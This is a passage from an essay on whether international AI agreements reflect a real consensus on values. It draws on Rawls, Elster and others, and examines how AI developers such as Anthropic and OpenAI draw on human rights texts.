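Traditions change, often for reasons of their own. Cohen gives the example of the Catholic Church, which long taught that "error has no rights" and that toleration was a concession to political weakness. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, it embraced religious freedom on principle, through a new reading of its old idea of human dignity. Cohen also sketches how Confucians and Muslims could come to support human rights from within their own traditions. A Confucian who owes duties to her parents can demand freedom from arbitrary arrest, because she cannot look after them if she is in prison. A Muslim can hold that people interpret God's law fallibly, and that claiming God's final judgment for oneself is a form of idolatry. Cohen claims only that these readings are available, not that they are the best readings of either tradition.

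Cohen holds that human rights are what people need for their society to treat them as members, whose interests count when it makes decisions. This account fits some of the AI texts well. A welfare agency that lets a model cut off payments and employs nobody to hear complaints treats claimants as people whose interests can be ignored. Both UNESCO's Recommendation and the Council of Europe's convention have clauses against this, and such clauses require considerably more than not torturing people.

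Cohen's argument makes the number of governments less relevant. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* starts from the observation that different religious, ethical and political outlooks largely agree on certain basic protections. Cohen thinks looking for such agreement is the wrong method. He thinks philosophers and citizens should work out which standards are reasonable for a diverse world, then hope that each tradition finds grounds to support them. A standard could pass that test even if half the world's governments rejected it. Cohen's essay therefore supports building human rights into AI more than it supports the claim that humanity already shares them.

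Gabriel wrote in 2020 that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. He set three conditions for one: the process must be genuinely intercultural and inclusive, the principles must give concrete guidance in a range of situations, and people must still endorse them after seeing them in practice. Governments have made progress on inclusion since then. The codes he discussed came largely from companies and rich countries, whereas delegates from 102 states negotiated UNESCO's text and kept an African idea in it. Progress on guidance is patchy, as the face recognition and lending cases showed. It is too early to judge whether support will last, though the American reversals are a bad sign.

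A narrow consensus probably does exist. Few governments, if any, would publicly defend denying people loans because of their race, helping terrorists make nerve agents or letting a computer start a nuclear war. This lack of open disagreement is better evidence of consensus than the count of 193 states.

### A modus vivendi, or less than one

A sceptic can explain almost the whole record by self-interest. The United States praised non-discrimination and restricted chip exports. In the convention talks, the United States and the EU each resisted the obligations that would have burdened them most. Russia defended domestic jurisdiction against the UN in 2024, and two years later it championed the UN's new AI bodies. On this view, governments use the same words because doing so commits them to little, and they will abandon those words when the balance of power shifts.

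Even calling the texts a modus vivendi may overstate what governments have agreed to. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between rival states that neither side gains by breaking, which requires real obligations on both sides. Most of the AI texts have not yet led the parties to stop doing anything. If a government ignores UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance, other governments have no bargain to call off, because they gave up nothing in return. The convention comes closer to a modus vivendi, but it is not in force.

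The weakness of the sceptic's case is that it can explain either choice a government makes, attributing a signature to the desire for a good reputation and a refusal to the desire for freedom to act. To be worth testing, the theory has to predict that governments will not accept burdensome rules that nobody could force on them. Some governments have accepted such rules. EU governments agreed in the AI Act to restrict their own police forces' use of live face recognition, though they fought for exceptions. Norway chose to apply the convention to private companies without conditions when it could have waited or chosen something looser. Neither decision is easy to explain by self-interest alone, but both come from rich European democracies, so they are weak evidence of values in the rest of the world.

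Interests and values can also mix within one government. A trade ministry may back a resolution to please Beijing, while the official who drafted the government's speech on it believes what the speech says. Finding a selfish motive therefore does not show that it was the only one.

### Agreement on rules without agreement on ends

Konstantinos Komaitis, a writer on internet policy, makes a different complaint about the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026). He writes that speakers kept invoking safety, accountability, inclusivity and human rights, and broadly agreed that AI needs governance, but disagreed completely about what governance is meant to achieve. Some saw AI as a source of growth, others as a tool of science, a weapon or a commercial product, and they could not agree whether to speed it up, hold it back or spread it more widely.

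Komaitis contrasts this with the internet. Democracies and autocracies fought over censorship and privacy there too, but they accepted that networks should be able to connect regardless of who owned them or where they were. Engineers and officials could build standards and institutions around that aim. He thinks AI has no equivalent shared aim. He also notes that the Dialogue mostly left out subjects such as mass surveillance, job losses, military uses and the concentration of corporate power. These are the most likely to divide governments, so leaving them out made the participants look more united than they were.

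The comparison slightly overstates how much the internet reflects shared values. Interoperability was an engineering goal, and governments that shared it still went on to block one another's websites. Similarly, an equally broad agreement on a common format for AI safety reports, for example, would not help a designer decide how a chatbot should discuss religion.

People with different goals can also agree on limits. Drivers going to different places still agree that nobody should drive drunk. Governments could likewise agree that AI should not help anyone build a nerve agent, even if one wants AI for hospitals and another wants it for exports. Designers need limits as much as they need goals, so this narrow consensus still has some value when governments disagree about goals.

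Komaitis's objection is much stronger when the choice of rule depends on the goal. Governments that want AI spread widely will want developers to release models and share technology, while those that fear AI or want to stay ahead will want developers to hold back. Limits on misuse don't settle that dispute. Komaitis still called the meeting "far from a failure", because it would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

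### How a truce can turn into conviction

Even if the sceptics are right about today's governments, people can come to believe in arrangements that they first accepted reluctantly. Rawls used the history of religious toleration to explain how this happens. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants accepted toleration because the alternative was endless war. Most people's religious and philosophical beliefs are loose enough that they can accept a political principle without deriving it from those beliefs. They can therefore come to value toleration for the peace it brings, and if they later notice a conflict with their faith, they may revise their faith. Trust grows as each side sees the other keep the terms. Rawls adds that it is hard to believe that people are damned after cooperating with them for a long time on fair terms.

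Rawls's *Political Liberalism* describes a stage between a truce and an overlapping consensus. In this *constitutional consensus*, the parties accept basic rights and democratic procedures for settling their rivalries, but they don't share deeper ideas about justice or what citizens owe one another. Political life then deepens the agreement, because groups that want to win a majority have to give reasons outsiders can accept, and judges deciding new cases have to explain what the constitution is for. Over time, people may come to support the principles on moral grounds, even if they could get away with abandoning them.

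AI diplomacy has few of the conditions that drive this process. Rawls's parties live under working institutions for generations and can see whether the others comply. UNESCO's Recommendation dates only from 2021, and governments have no common court or legislature in which to argue about its meaning. The OECD's published company reports and UNESCO's readiness assessments give outsiders some information about what companies and governments are doing, though participation in both is voluntary.

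In the expanded edition of the book, Rawls (2005) also limits his own hope by including autocracy and dictatorship among the unreasonable doctrines that can abide by a constitutional regime only as a modus vivendi. He was writing about doctrines within a democracy, not foreign governments. But if he was right, it is hard to expect a dictatorship to go through the same stages just because its ambassador has accepted a text on AI.

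A government would confirm that it is moving in this direction by keeping a rule after the rule became inconvenient. For example, a new government might retain its opponents' AI law, or a country that had built the best surveillance software might still refuse to use it on dissidents. The evidence from the United States is mixed. The country stayed in the Hiroshima Process after President Trump took office, but he revoked the order that the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from. Morocco's withdrawal of its reservations on marriage, 18 years after it joined the convention on discrimination against women, looks more like what Rawls had in mind, but AI diplomacy is too recent to offer a comparable case.

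### When hypocrisy constrains

The political theorist Jon Elster thought that insincere speakers could do some good without becoming sincere, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the making of constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. Delegates who speak in public usually have to present what they want as a matter of principle, because an audience will not accept open self-interest. The principle then restricts them, since a speaker who appealed to equality when it helped him looks bad if he drops it when it hurts him. Nobody would believe him if the principle fit his interests too perfectly, so he also has to choose one that concedes something to others.

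The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best historical case for applying this to states. The Soviet Union signed this non-binding text largely because it confirmed Europe's post-war borders, and accepted a passage on human rights in return. The next year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to monitor whether their government complied, and Czechoslovak dissidents later cited the Act in Charter 77. The Soviet authorities jailed or exiled most of the Moscow group, which disbanded in 1982. But dissidents and foreign governments had been able to quote the Act, and many historians think it helped weaken the regimes that had signed it.

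A small test in AI diplomacy suggests that accusations of hypocrisy have little force when they come from a rival. In July 2024, China quoted the shared phrase about a "non-discriminatory business environment" against American restrictions. The United States neither softened its measures nor found them harder to defend. The Treasury finalised its rule on investment in Chinese technology that October, and officials kept citing national security, which most audiences at home also accept as a principle.

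Domestic critics may have more influence, as they did with the human rights treaties that Simmons studied. A Brazilian or Indian campaigner who quotes UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance in court, or to a minister before an election, is harder to ignore than a foreign ambassador. Elster's idea would gain support if a government then scaled back a system, or if leaked documents showed officials advising against one because they would have to explain it. It would gain some support even if the government only felt obliged to answer its critics.

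The mechanism also needs an audience, but diplomats settled the wording of both 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI in private. The Philadelphia convention also met in secret, which Elster thought made it easier for delegates to change their minds but also to bargain frankly, as they did over slavery.

If Elster is right, an agreement can improve conduct even if its signatories do not share its values. This is a reason to want such agreements, but it is not evidence of consensus, because a government that behaves better for fear of embarrassment shows only that other people hold those values.

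### Decent societies that are not liberal

Any worldwide agreement raises the worry that half the governments in it are not democratic. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1993) argued that some non-liberal societies could accept principles of international justice for good reasons. He imagined that representatives of liberal democracies would first choose principles for relations between peoples, including a limited set of human rights. Representatives of what he called decent hierarchical peoples would then accept the same principles.

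Rawls developed the idea of a decent people in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). A decent people does not attack its neighbours. Its legal system secures basic human rights and follows an idea of the common good that its judges and officials sincerely hold. It need not hold elections in which every individual has an equal vote, but it must consult the groups that make up society, let them dissent and give them a serious answer. Rawls invented a Muslim country, Kazanistan, to show what such a people could look like. He wrote about "peoples" rather than states because he thought of states as pursuing their interests with too little regard for what is reasonable.

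Audard finds Rawls's standards for tolerating non-liberal societies too relaxed and says they excuse too many limits on human rights. She also reports the opposite complaint, from writers such as John Gray, that Rawls extended a liberal idea of justice to cultures that may not accept it. Brown (2002), in *The construction of a ‘realistic utopia’*, places the agreement between liberal and decent peoples in what Rawls called ideal theory. The agreement describes what such peoples would have reason to accept, not what existing governments have accepted.

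If Rawls is right, a society can sincerely respect some human rights without being democratic, so the absence of democracy from the General Assembly's AI resolutions is not proof that their human rights language is empty. Cohen makes a related argument that people who value toleration should hold other societies to a less demanding standard than their own, because pressing a liberal rule on people who reject it interferes with their right to govern themselves.

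But Rawls's list would give an AI designer little guidance. It protects life, some personal liberty, property and formal equality, meaning that courts treat similar cases alike. It leaves out full freedom of speech and association, elections, and a general ban on discrimination. It has nothing specific on transparency or privacy, which feature in most AI principles. The societies Rawls had in mind could all be decent and still disagree about biased algorithms.

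Rawls also did not expect every government to join the agreement he described. He excluded aggressive states that violate human rights, and even benevolent rulers who give their people no say. A consensus that includes North Korea therefore cannot be that agreement, although a smaller consensus within it might be. Finding it would require checking which non-democratic governments consult people about AI and act on the answers. If the United Arab Emirates or Viet Nam, both members of the G7's Friends Group, published a draft rule on police cameras and changed it in response to objections from the people under surveillance, that would be better evidence of decency in Rawls's sense than either country's membership.

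### How AI companies have used human rights texts

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude is the clearest case of a developer drawing values from an agreement between states. The company turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into principles for training. A model compared two possible answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, such as encouraging freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Other principles came from sources with less standing, such as Apple's terms of service.

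Anthropic explained that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights seemed to be one of the most representative sources of human values it could find. It said that people from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted the Declaration and that all 193 UN members had ratified it at least in part. States do not ratify declarations, but every UN member has ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties that followed. More importantly, ratification is only moderate evidence of a government's values and weaker evidence of its people's. The Declaration may still have been a sensible starting point, because most alternatives represent far fewer people.

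The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not mention human rights by name. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to give special weight to those concerned with cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. This is close to what Gabriel wanted, but it does not depend on a list that governments have adopted.

OpenAI took a different approach in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Since the autumn of 2025, the company has called human safety and human rights paramount there and ruled out using its models for genocide, torture, forced labour or mass surveillance, among other things. It does not derive this list from a treaty, though international law defines several of the terms. Like UNESCO, OpenAI does not define mass surveillance.

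Two companies are a small sample, but neither now bases its model's values on what governments have signed. Gabriel's emphasis has shifted in a similar way. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, so that developers can justify its conduct to the people it affects. A vote or a treaty could be part of such a process, but the justification would come from how people reached the principles rather than from a claim that everyone already held them.

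### What a developer could take from the texts

A developer can reasonably use the agreements as a minimum. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* proposes treating human rights as a baseline that is recognized across cultures and can be built on for particular communities. The safest parts of that baseline are specific rules that no government defends violating, such as refusing to help with weapons of mass destruction and not excluding people by race. A developer probably had these rules already, but it can now cite the agreements if a customer calls the rules Western.

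Some of the procedural clauses are almost as useful. Governments that disagree about what makes a decision fair have accepted that people should know when a machine has made one, get reasons for it and be able to complain. The commitment is stronger in some texts than in others, and the Chinese-drafted resolution has no such clause, though China accepted similar ones in the other resolution and at UNESCO. A company that sells a model to welfare offices could include an explanation and a way to reach a member of staff in every country, without having to decide what justice requires.

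Another possible reason to keep the list short is that a minimal account of human rights may give more definite answers. *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights* (Simpson, 2021) develops this point. Definite answers would suit engineers, who need to know what to build. But a short list can be definite partly because it leaves out the hard cases, which will come up every day for a chatbot with millions of users.

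On contested subjects, the record of disputes is more useful to an AI developer than the adopted wording because it shows where governments refused to agree, for example on sexual orientation or on what happens when a custom conflicts with a right. The developer has to choose on these subjects, and it should give its own reasons rather than claim a mandate from 193 states. It can also often help a user without taking a side on every question.

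Suppose a woman in Cairo asks an assistant how her family will divide her late father's estate. Under the Islamic rules in Egyptian law, a daughter generally receives half as much as a son. The assistant can explain her share, tell her how to claim it if her brothers try to keep it from her, and add, if she asks, that some Egyptians are campaigning to change the rule. If she asks whether the rule is fair, the assistant can set out the arguments on each side or give its own view. It should not tell her that the world has agreed on the answer, because Egypt put its disagreement in writing when it ratified the convention on discrimination against women.
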